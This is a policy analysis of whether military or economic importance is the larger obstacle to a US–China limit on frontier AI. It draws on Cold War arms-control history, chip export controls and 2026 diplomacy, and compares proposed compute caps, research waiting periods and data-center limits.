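Governments might refuse to limit AI mainly because it could help them win wars, and only secondarily because it makes money. The arms agreements of 1972, the American withdrawal in 2002 and recent US export policy all support this military explanation over the economic one in step 4 of the objection. But no government has yet had to weigh its security against an economic loss as large as the one a long limit on frontier AI could cause.

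### What each explanation predicts

Both explanations fit the lack of a limit on AI between the United States and China, because frontier AI matters to economic growth and to national security. They predict different outcomes in other situations.

| Situation | If economic importance is the larger obstacle | If military importance is the larger obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A weapon has no civilian use | Rivals can limit it fairly easily | Rivals resist limiting it if it is useful in war |
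| A country leaves an agreement | The technology has become more profitable | The threats it faces have changed |
| AI sales might help a rival | The government protects the sales | The government gives up the sales |
| A limit on military AI would cost businesses nothing | Governments accept it | Governments refuse it if it would weaken their forces |
| Leaders explain why they reject a limit | They mention growth, jobs and profits | They mention falling behind or being cheated |

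As in the earlier game, a military advantage over a rival cancels out when both sides hold back. Military importance can still prevent an agreement if it makes cheating more tempting, if the leading country wants to keep its lead, or if the weapon is also useful against countries outside the agreement.

### Multiple warheads in 1972

A missile with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs) can attack several targets at once. MIRVs had no civilian use, so if economic value were the main obstacle to limiting a weapon, they should have been about as easy to limit as interceptors. But the 1972 agreements limited the number of missile launchers and left each country free to put more warheads on each missile.

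The two governments had discussed banning MIRVs. In April 1970 the United States proposed to ban testing and deployment, with on-site inspections. The Soviet Union proposed to ban production and deployment but allow testing. Each proposal suited the country that made it. The United States had been testing MIRVs since 1968 and was about to deploy them, while the Soviet Union did not test its own until 1973, so a ban on tests would have stopped the Soviet Union from catching up.

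Without a ban, MIRVs let the United States strike many more targets with the same number of launchers. The Air Force put three warheads on each of 550 Minuteman III missiles, and the Navy put about ten on each of the 496 Poseidon missiles aboard 31 submarines. The missiles previously in those silos and launch tubes could each strike one target, or 1,046 in all. The new missiles could strike about 6,600.

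One of the main arguments for MIRVs had been that they could overwhelm Soviet missile defenses. The ABM Treaty largely removed that reason by tightly limiting those defenses, yet the United States kept installing MIRVs. MIRVs also let American planners cover more military targets, and the United States was ahead in this technology.

Difficulty with verification is another possible reason for the failure. A satellite can count silos, but it cannot see how many warheads a missile carries. This would weaken the military explanation without supporting the economic one, since the problem had nothing to do with commerce. Verification is only a partial explanation, however, because each country could observe the other's flight tests from a distance. A ban on tests would have been easier to check than a ban on deployment, but the Soviet Union would not accept a test ban while it was behind.

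### The withdrawal from the ABM Treaty

When the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002, there was still no civilian market for interceptors. The government spent about $8 billion on missile defense that year, less than 0.1 percent of US output. Contractors had wanted more of this work for decades, so their interest does not explain why the government withdrew when it did.

The threats had changed. In July 1998 a commission led by Donald Rumsfeld, later Bush's secretary of defense, warned that North Korea or Iran could have a missile able to reach the United States within about five years of deciding to build one. The next month North Korea fired a rocket over Japan. In March 1999 the Senate voted 97 to 3 for a bill that committed the country to deploying a national missile defense as soon as the technology was ready. In December 2001, three months after the September 11 attacks,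 Bush argued that the treaty kept the government from protecting Americans against terrorists and hostile states.

The Soviet Union had also collapsed, which made a race between American defenses and Russian missiles seem less likely. President Vladimir Putin called the American decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia renounced START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles but had never entered into force.

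Strategic reasons were therefore enough to end a limit that had lasted thirty years. The withdrawal cannot show whether economic reasons would also have been enough, because missile defense never had a civilian market.

### AI revenue that governments have given up

American export controls test the two explanations on AI itself. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, even though this hurt its own chip companies. Nvidia's revenue from China was still about $17 billion in its financial year ending in January 2025, or 13 percent of its total revenue.

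In April 2025 the government also required a license for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mainly for inventory it could no longer sell. It also reported that it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20 chips that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the following quarter.

The lost sales come to $10.5 billion in half a year, or $21 billion at an annual rate. The government was therefore willing to give up sales approaching the low estimate of the yearly cost of a one-year delay in frontier AI ($30 billion), but only a small fraction of the high estimate ($600 billion). The sales figure overstates the loss to American output, because factories in Asia make the chips.

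The government soon relaxed the restrictions, which fits the economic explanation better than the military one. In July 2025 it said it would license H20 sales, and in August Nvidia agreed to hand over 15 percent of the revenue from them. In December Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the much more powerful H200 in return for 25 percent.

AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that on November 16 the Commerce Department again tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centers where Chinese customers rent computing power. The H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy.

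China was ordering few of the American chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent linked this to China's effort to build its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind. If he is right, China is also making an economic sacrifice, since its companies could do more with the better American chips. In return, it becomes less dependent on a rival that has already cut off its supply more than once.

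In June 2026 the US government went beyond chips with an order that cut foreign nationals off from Anthropic's newest models. The order put at risk the sales of an American developer that was already making heavy losses. Investors still had enough confidence in Anthropic to buy its shares five months later.

These measures show that the US government will give up some AI revenue for security, but they are weaker evidence that it would accept a mutual limit. An export control slows a rival while American developers continue, so the US gains a larger lead in exchange for the lost revenue. A mutual limit would sacrifice more economic benefit without increasing the lead. A government that accepts export controls might still refuse a mutual limit, either to gain the economic benefits of better models or to stay ahead.

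### Dasdan's argument for the economic explanation

Dasdan (2025) argues in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that economic competition would drive AI development even if countries overcame their military rivalry. The paper, a working draft from December 2025, compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions. The table gives its ratings for nuclear weapons and AI.

| Dimension | Nuclear weapons | AI |
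|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | High, military only | Extreme, military and economic |
| Separating military from civilian work | Possible by monitoring uranium enrichment | Impossible |
| Verification | Inspectors can observe materials | Inspectors cannot observe software |
| Effect on a developer's reputation | Stigma | Prestige |
| Barriers to entry | Very high | Low |
| Substitutes | Conventional weapons | None |
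| Time available for an agreement | Decades | Years |
| Motives for development | Military only | Military and economic |

AI has the worst rating on every dimension, which makes the comparison less useful for deciding between the two explanations. If AI and nuclear weapons differed only in their economic value, a difference in how far governments limited them would suggest that economic value was the reason. But they differ in eight ways, and any of these could be responsible.

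Some of the ratings are also open to dispute. Dasdan calls the motives for nuclear development purely military, except for civilian nuclear power, which "proved separable" from weapons. But planners expected valuable civilian uses as early as 1946, and enrichment plants can still produce both reactor fuel and weapons material. If nuclear technology had considerable economic value and governments still restricted its spread, economic value may be a smaller obstacle to restrictions than Dasdan's comparison suggests.

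The rating for barriers to entry also looks doubtful. Dasdan estimates that frontier development costs hundreds of millions of dollars and expects better algorithms to lower the cost. But by 2026, companies were investing far more than that, and only a few could compete at the frontier.

Dasdan's evidence that economic competition is enough to prevent restraint comes mainly from labor markets. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted a 15-hour working week. Productivity has since risen about eightfold, but people still work roughly twice as long as he expected. Dasdan's explanation is that a company will lose customers if it cuts hours and its competitors do not. This example involves no military rivalry, so it does show that economic competition alone can be enough.

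The comparison between companies and countries is imperfect, because a government can impose the same working hours on every company within its borders. Dasdan replies that even European labor laws have had only partial success, since companies also face foreign competitors. There is no world government to impose an AI limit on both the United States and China.

Dasdan cites the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, as evidence about AI governance. This example fits the military explanation better, since neither army was competing for customers. It is also weak evidence about peacetime agreements, because a country fighting for survival has much less reason to hold back.

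Dasdan describes economic competition as an independent cause and, in the same passage, argues that military needs would speed up AI even if companies agreed to slow down. Because Dasdan does not rank the two motives, the paper better supports the view that there are two obstacles than the view that the economic one is larger.

### The summit in September 2026

Xi Jinping visited Washington from September 23 to 25, less than two weeks after Amodei called for slower AI development. In *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, Forlini (2026) reports that Altman suggested the two presidents could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety. Paul Triolo, a technology policy adviser, told Forlini that any agreement was "a long way" off because the governments had not settled basic questions such as which models to test and how.

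The summit produced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but no limits. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh among the eight outcomes. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to disclose.

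China's Commerce Ministry announced on September 24 that Chinese and US officials had held a first AI dialogue during the latest round of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The leaders then scheduled another exchange for November.

It is less clear whether that exchange took place. On November 10, Secretary of State Marco Rubio mentioned conversations "at a technical level" but had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as upcoming and found no public information about who would staff the incident channel. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, but Xinhua's report on the meeting,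 *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention a session of the dialogue.

The Americans had wanted to raise a security matter, the monitoring of cyberattacks directed by AI, as one of the topics, according to Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). So holding the first session within trade talks may not mean that both governments regard AI as an economic subject.

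### The reasons each government gave

American officials spoke most often about staying ahead. On September 14 Trump wrote, "Whoever wins AI, wins!" At the September summit, he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Leadership could mean a stronger military, prestige or a larger share of the world market, so these statements do not clearly support either explanation.

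Bessent gave the clearest security reason on November 20, when he argued that American AI companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. This is a reason to reject a limit even if AI earned no money, since a limit would take away one of the United States' means of protecting itself.

Economic reasons were surprisingly rare. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), when Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump said that it "won't stop our progress", and in Shenzhen he opposed global rules that could constrain AI. Neither remark clearly refers to growth, jobs or profits, though both may reflect concern about the economy.

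Chinese officials gave mostly other reasons. In September the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering" that would hamper global governance. Two weeks later he said that China was willing to continue the dialogue with the United States but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In Shenzhen Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. He did not propose a limit, but the Chinese account does not show him rejecting one on economic or military grounds.

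George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, gave Forlini a more strategic interpretation. He described AI as Xi's "once-in-a-lifetime chance to reshape the technological balance of power" and said Xi was unhappy with American efforts to contain China's progress. If Chen is right, China's main objection to a limit would be that it might freeze China in second place. That is a concern about relative power, which could be economic, military or both.

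The statements therefore slightly favor the military explanation, because they contain one clear security reason for rejecting a limit and no clear economic one. But they are weak evidence of what the leaders think, because a president can defend a policy more easily by citing foreign threats than company profits, and Xi has little to gain from telling the United States how much China needs AI for growth.

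### An agreement on military decisions

One result of the Shenzhen meeting suggests that military importance is not the larger obstacle. Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be able to take major military action by itself. He added that this had nothing to do with competition between the two countries. Such a rule would cost AI companies almost nothing. If military importance were the larger obstacle, one might expect the two presidents to have had more trouble agreeing on this rule than on one for commercial AI.

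But the rule also does little to restrict their armed forces. It does not reduce the number of weapons, prevent either country from improving its military AI or define how much a human has to do. A commander who approves a list of targets in a few seconds might satisfy it. Neither government has described a way to check compliance, and Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention military decisions. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi had affirmed a similar principle for decisions to use nuclear weapons, and it didn't limit either country's arsenal.

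A stronger test would be a verified limit on military AI that cost businesses nothing but took away something both armed forces wanted. If the two governments accepted that limit but refused one on commercial models, the economic explanation would be much more convincing.

### When either cause would be enough

Economic importance and military importance might each be enough to prevent a limit. If so, which is larger makes no practical difference, because removing one would leave the other in place. Past cases give some idea of how often each has been enough. The grouping below is rough, and some cases could belong elsewhere, such as oil, which matters to armies as well as drivers.

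| | Low economic importance | High economic importance |
|---|---|---|
| **Low military importance** | Nuclear weapons on the seabed: banned in 1971 | CFCs: phased out<br>Fossil fuels: no strict global limit |
| **High military importance** | Interceptors: limited from 1972 to 2002<br>MIRVs: not limited in 1972 | Satellites: talks on anti-satellite weapons, begun in 1978, failed<br>Frontier AI: no limit so far |

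Governments failed to limit MIRVs, which had little economic importance, and failed to limit fossil fuels strictly, though much less military security was at stake. Limits can therefore fail when either military or economic importance is high, even if the other is much lower. But neither always prevents an agreement, since governments did limit interceptors, which had military importance, and CFCs, which had economic importance.

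Frontier AI is in the most difficult group, which has few cases and no clear success. Negotiators would probably have to deal with both mistrust and the economic losses from limits. A fall in AI's economic value would not make China trust American promises, and better military relations between the two countries would not compensate either of them for slower growth.

### Wealth as a source of military power

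The two explanations also overlap, because a richer country can afford a stronger military. Suppose the United States produces $30 trillion a year and spends 3 percent of it, or $900 billion, on defense. In the high estimate, a one-year delay in frontier AI lowers later output by 2 percent. At the same rate of spending, the United States would then spend $18 billion less on defense each year.

China would lose output too. If its economy shrank by the same 2 percent, from $20 trillion to $19.6 trillion, the American economy would still be 1.5 times as large. A government that valued economic growth only as a source of power over its rival would have lost nothing it cared about. Economic value would then cancel out as military advantage does, and the strongest theoretical reason for step 4 would disappear.

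The loss would not cancel out if one country expected to gain more from AI. Suppose that new models would add 2 percent a year to American output and 1 percent to Chinese output. Over ten years, ignoring other growth, the American economy would go from 1.5 times the size of China's to about 1.66 times. A permanent cap would prevent that relative gain, so the United States might refuse it for reasons of power even if it were not concerned about American living standards. If China expected the larger gain, it would have the same reason to refuse.

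Governments also value prosperity apart from its effect on their relative power, because voters punish recessions and even unelected leaders fear unrest. To that extent, the economic loss from a limit still matters to them even if the limit affects both countries equally. A government worried about its relative power needs a deal that assures it the other side will slow down as much as it does, while one worried about living standards needs a limit that leaves most of AI's economic value intact.

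## Limits on part of AI

The main reply to the objection is that the ABM Treaty should be compared with a limit on one part of AI that leaves the rest of the industry free to grow. The treaty limited only nationwide missile defense, not missiles, radars or space technology in general, and both countries went on building rockets, satellites, air defenses and warheads.

The reply works only if some part of AI is dangerous enough to be worth limiting and can be given up at a low enough economic cost. Recent proposals would limit very different parts of AI, at costs ranging from almost nothing to a large share of future growth.

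### A cap on training and a ban on some research

The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) aims to postpone superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which might take decades. Its draft agreement caps training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

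| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run, which may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

The cap is lower than the level leading developers had already reached. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴. People could keep using those models, but nobody could retrain them with more than 10²³ operations.

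Each country would have 120 days to bring its larger chip clusters into declared facilities, so that the cap could be enforced. The rule would cover any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors, cameras and power measurements would help show whether operators were training new models or running old ones. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a cheater could do little with a cluster small enough to escape the rule.

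Better algorithms would undermine this system. If efficiency triples each year, the rate cited earlier and also used by Scher and colleagues, a developer could match DeepSeek-V3 after one year without exceeding the cap. After three years, one H100 could do the work that 27 H100s did at the start, and 27 is more than the draft allows outside declared facilities.

The draft therefore also restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across many sites, and more efficient AI chips. Officials would interview researchers and might place auditors in organizations whose work came close to the restricted research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to keep track of. But these measures go well beyond the ABM Treaty, which restricted field testing and deployment but not laboratory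 research, partly because satellites could not monitor work inside a laboratory.

The United States and China would be the first members of the executive council, which could order a surprise inspection only by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own site. Under *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which has the same training limits, a majority of a 15-member council could order one. Neither country could then block an inspection alone, but two great powers would have to obey a council in which they held two of the 15 votes.

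Leaving would also be harder than under the 1972 treaty. A country would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. If it then tried to build superintelligence, the draft would let other members sabotage or bomb its facilities as a last resort.

Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would forgo useful capabilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets. If new models add between 0.1 and 2 percentage points to growth each year, as the earlier estimates assumed, a ten-year halt would leave American output 1 to 20 percent lower in the tenth year, a loss of $300 billion to $6 trillion in that year alone. The loss would be smaller if specialized AI such as AlphaFold, which the draft agreement would still allow, could do some of the work of better general models.

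### Amodei's ladder and the waiting period

Amodei would restrict much less of the industry. In September, he proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each leading company with roughly an employee's access. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Democratic governments would also try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, perhaps starting with bans on narrow dangerous uses and working up to a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement.

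The least restrictive limits on AI would do little economic harm. For example, no legitimate business needs AI to build a biological weapon, so a ban on that use would leave commerce intact, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did. But compliance would be hard to verify, because a government could break the ban with an ordinary model in a secret laboratory. The ban also would not slow the development of a system that its developer could not control.

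Amodei's November outline for American legislation gives a concrete version of the most ambitious limits. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, accept outside tests and admit evaluators. The government could block models whose safeguards were inadequate for their capabilities. To limit the speed of development, the outline proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which nobody could use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could extend the waiting period.

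Suppose a company finishes a model on March 1. Under a 90-day wait, the company could sell the model as soon as it passed the required tests, and researchers there could use it for safety work. The company could not use it to improve its next model until May 30.

Among the proposals that could slow frontier AI, this one most resembles the ABM Treaty, because it restricts one use of a technology and leaves the technology on sale. The evaluators inside each company would check compliance, but they would need a clear rule, because developers already use AI throughout their work. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. Amodei acknowledges that self-improvement ranges from routine programming to a model that builds its successor unaided. A company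 might also avoid the wait through a series of small upgrades, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last. The ABM Treaty had a similar problem with tests "in an ABM mode".

The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted for itself exempts safety and security work, as Parekh notes.

### How much time the waits would buy

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated the effect of both waits. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median delays:

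| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The estimates are very uncertain. The first row also assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. By contrast, in the same model, Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate.

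If the 60–90-day rule delayed all the benefits of new models by four months, it would cost $10 billion to $200 billion of American output in each later year, a third as much as a one-year delay.

Critics, including the mathematician Olle Häggström, think the waits are far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off. Waiting fourteen days for each would add up to 84 days. Even the legal wait falls short of Amodei's own goal. He wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Lifland's estimates come to less than half a year. An agency could close the gap by lengthening the wait, but that would also raise the economic cost.

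Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter, so no domestic rule could provide enough time without a deal with China. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research first, then try hard to negotiate, and resume slowly only if China seemed determined to race.

### Caps on research computing and on data centers

Lifland prefers another partial limit, a cap on the computing power that companies devote to AI research and development. Companies could still use as many chips as they liked to serve customers. For example, a developer with a million chips might be allowed to use 100,000 of them for research. Inspectors would then have to distinguish the chips used for research from identical chips used to serve customers, possibly in the same building.

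A cap on new data centers would be cruder but easier to check. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of them they build, on the grounds that recursive self-improvement depends on huge additions of capacity. Satellites and electricity records could reveal most violations. But the cap would restrict customers as well as researchers, because a hospital or bank that wants to run more AI also needs data centers. It would reduce the construction and chip spending that now supports American growth, and companies could still move existing chips from serving customers to research.

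The table compares these proposals with the treaty of 1972.

| What the limit covers | What stays free | How to check it | American output forgone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationwide missile defense (1972) | Air defense, space technology, most radars | Satellites | None, and taxpayers saved money |
| Narrow dangerous uses of AI | Nearly all AI | Difficult, since ordinary models may be enough | Close to zero |
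| Use of new models in AI research for 60–90 days | Sales, existing models, safety work | Evaluators inside companies | $10–200 billion in each later year |
| Computing power for AI research | Running models for customers | Inspectors who can tell research from customer service | Depends on the cap |
| New data-center capacity | All work in existing data centers | Satellites and electricity records | Depends on the cap, but includes lost customer use |
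| Training above 10²⁴ operations, and some research | Existing models and most specialized AI | Chip registers, inspectors, interviews | $300 billion to $6 trillion in the tenth year |

### Algorithmic progress and compute caps

A cap on training compute alone still lets developers build more capable models by using that compute more efficiently. The 1972 freeze on missile launchers had the same weakness because the United States could still add warheads to its missiles.

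Scher and colleagues set their cap low partly to leave a margin for better algorithms, and they restrict research to slow the discovery of new ones. But the more progress depends on algorithms, the more the agreement depends on the research ban, which is the hardest part to check. A single idea can also make a large difference. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A different approach to AI might need far fewer chips, and Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would fail if such an approach succeeded.

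A cap on research computing would address algorithmic progress more directly. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so with fewer chips they would probably find better algorithms more slowly. This is a reason to limit the total computing power used for research instead of the size of each training run.

Governments could also limit capabilities directly, as Amodei suggests in his final principle. This avoids the problem of using compute as a proxy, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before its developer trains it. Lifland expects disputes over which models officials should block, but he still wants the government to have the power to block them.

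### Dodge and Hochberg's objection

Dodge and Hochberg reject all such limits. Arms control counts weapons and caps their number, and they call it a category error to treat AI the same way. In their view AI is a general capability that countries build from chips, factories, talent and electricity, none of which suits inspections or ceilings. One model can prepare a legal brief, a phishing campaign and a protein design on the same day, and an inspector would see no change in inventory. (Claude wrote most of the section that makes this argument, according to a footnote.)

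Dodge and Hochberg also expect that American courts would enforce an agreement against American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure its own side ignored it. China is behind in advanced models and chips, so it would gain from any rule that slowed the leader. They want the United States to move as fast as possible and deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and expertise.

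The point about inventory is a strong argument against bans on particular uses. It is weaker against a cap on training or research computing, which would apply whatever the model was for. Dodge and Hochberg's policy also depends on controlling physical inputs. If the United States can keep chips from China because few companies make them, inspectors could track chips under a treaty for the same reason.

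Dodge and Hochberg anticipate this argument and reply that restricted chips get past the existing controls. Singapore has charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and at least eleven Chinese entities have sought access to such chips through cloud services. Those cases count against export controls at least as much as against a treaty, because an exporting country has no inspectors inside China. Dodge and Hochberg also cite estimates that Western control of the bottlenecks will last five to ten years. After that, export controls would lose most of their force, but a treaty could still work if China admitted inspectors to its own chip factories.

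Unequal compliance is a harder problem to solve. The United States had time to argue about the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk for six years, but a secret training run might be over in months. Scher and colleagues propose offering whistleblowers asylum and protection from retaliation, but a Chinese engineer who reported a state project would take a much greater risk than an American who reported a company. A deal that relied mainly on whistleblowers would therefore favor China. Inspectors with continuous access to chips would reduce this advantage, but only at declared sites.

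### When the dangerous part is also the profitable part

Interceptors were the destabilizing part of missile technology, and they had no civilian customers. The destabilizing part of AI may be harder to separate from the commercially valuable part. Automated AI research worries Amodei most, but it could also turn AI's modest contribution to growth into a very large one. A permanent ban on that research might give up most of the value that investors expect from AI.

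A waiting period partly avoids this problem. Companies could earn money by selling a new model while they waited to use it in research. If every leading developer had to wait equally long, none would lose its place to a competitor. Most of the benefits of later models would arrive a few months late rather than disappear.

These replies become weaker as the limit becomes longer. If better models would have helped discover new medicines, a ten-year halt would deprive patients who needed them in the meantime, even if the medicines eventually arrived. A limit on part of AI therefore avoids the economic objection only if it is narrow or short, and such limits do the least to prevent a loss of control. The governments might still accept a long limit if they believed the danger was great enough, but it would require a real economic sacrifice, which the 1972 limits on missile defense did not.

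### China and second place

Salib and Simon Goldstein warned in October 2026 that China will refuse a permanent second place. Their warning applies to some proposals more than others. If American and Chinese developers both had to wait 90 days before using each new model in research, the American lead would probably survive, as Amodei wants. A common cap of 10²⁴ operations would let China catch up. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". Their proposal would meet China's objection but give the United States a reason to object.

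The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 suggests that a government may tolerate second place for a while, particularly if it could not afford an arms race, but resent it more as it grows stronger. Japan accepted a battleship fleet three-fifths the size of the American or British fleet, then gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty.

To overcome China's reluctance, Salib and Goldstein propose that the United States threaten to restrict trade sharply. The economic argument would then favor a limit, because trade between the two countries could be used to enforce it. The strength of the threat depends on how much China expects to lose by accepting the limit. By the earlier estimates, a one-year delay would cost China $20 billion of output in each later year in the low case and $400 billion in the high case. The United States imported about $440 billion of Chinese goods in 2024. Threatening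 a tenth of those sales, or $44 billion a year, could outweigh the low figure. In the high case, even a complete embargo might not be enough, because China could sell some of the goods elsewhere.

China can also retaliate. In 2025 it answered American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, which manufacturers around the world need for magnets and electronics. American importers and retailers would also oppose a trade war, so the threat would give another group of businesses a reason to fight the agreement.

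The United States could start limiting AI without China. Lifland and colleagues argue that a domestic slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. Dodge and Hochberg lend this some support, since they think DeepSeek almost certainly trained its model on the outputs of Western ones. But imitation cannot explain all Chinese progress, and the American lead would shrink if Chinese researchers kept advancing on their own while American companies slowed down.

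### How a limit would end

An end date makes a limit less burdensome and makes it easier to accept being in second place. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how governments might decide when to relax a cap on training compute. It surveys earlier agreements on weapons and the environment, including the ABM Treaty, and finds that none specified an achievement that would end it. Most set out how an unhappy member could leave.

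Finke judges possible conditions for lifting the cap by whether they measure the real danger, whether everyone can tell when they have been met, how much freedom they leave each country, and whether earlier treaties offer a precedent. Measuring the danger matters most, but it is difficult. If governments promised to lift the cap after a period without serious AI incidents, for example, someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident. Companies with money at stake would also try to meet the wording of a condition, whether or not the danger had passed.

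Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A member could leave after extraordinary events with four months' notice, compared with six months under the ABM Treaty. Four months is about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data center has taken.

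The short notice period is meant to let members respond if a country outside the agreement starts to catch up. It would also let a member leave before the others had much time to prepare. Scher and colleagues instead chose a 12-month notice period and would have a departing country surrender its chips, to stop it from racing ahead.

A fixed cap could also lose much of its effect over five years. Finke expects AI to keep improving under it through better data and algorithms. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a developer could get 243 times as much from the same number of operations after five years. Developers confident that the agreement would expire could also spend its last years preparing larger projects, so a five-year limit might delay AI progress by much less than five years.
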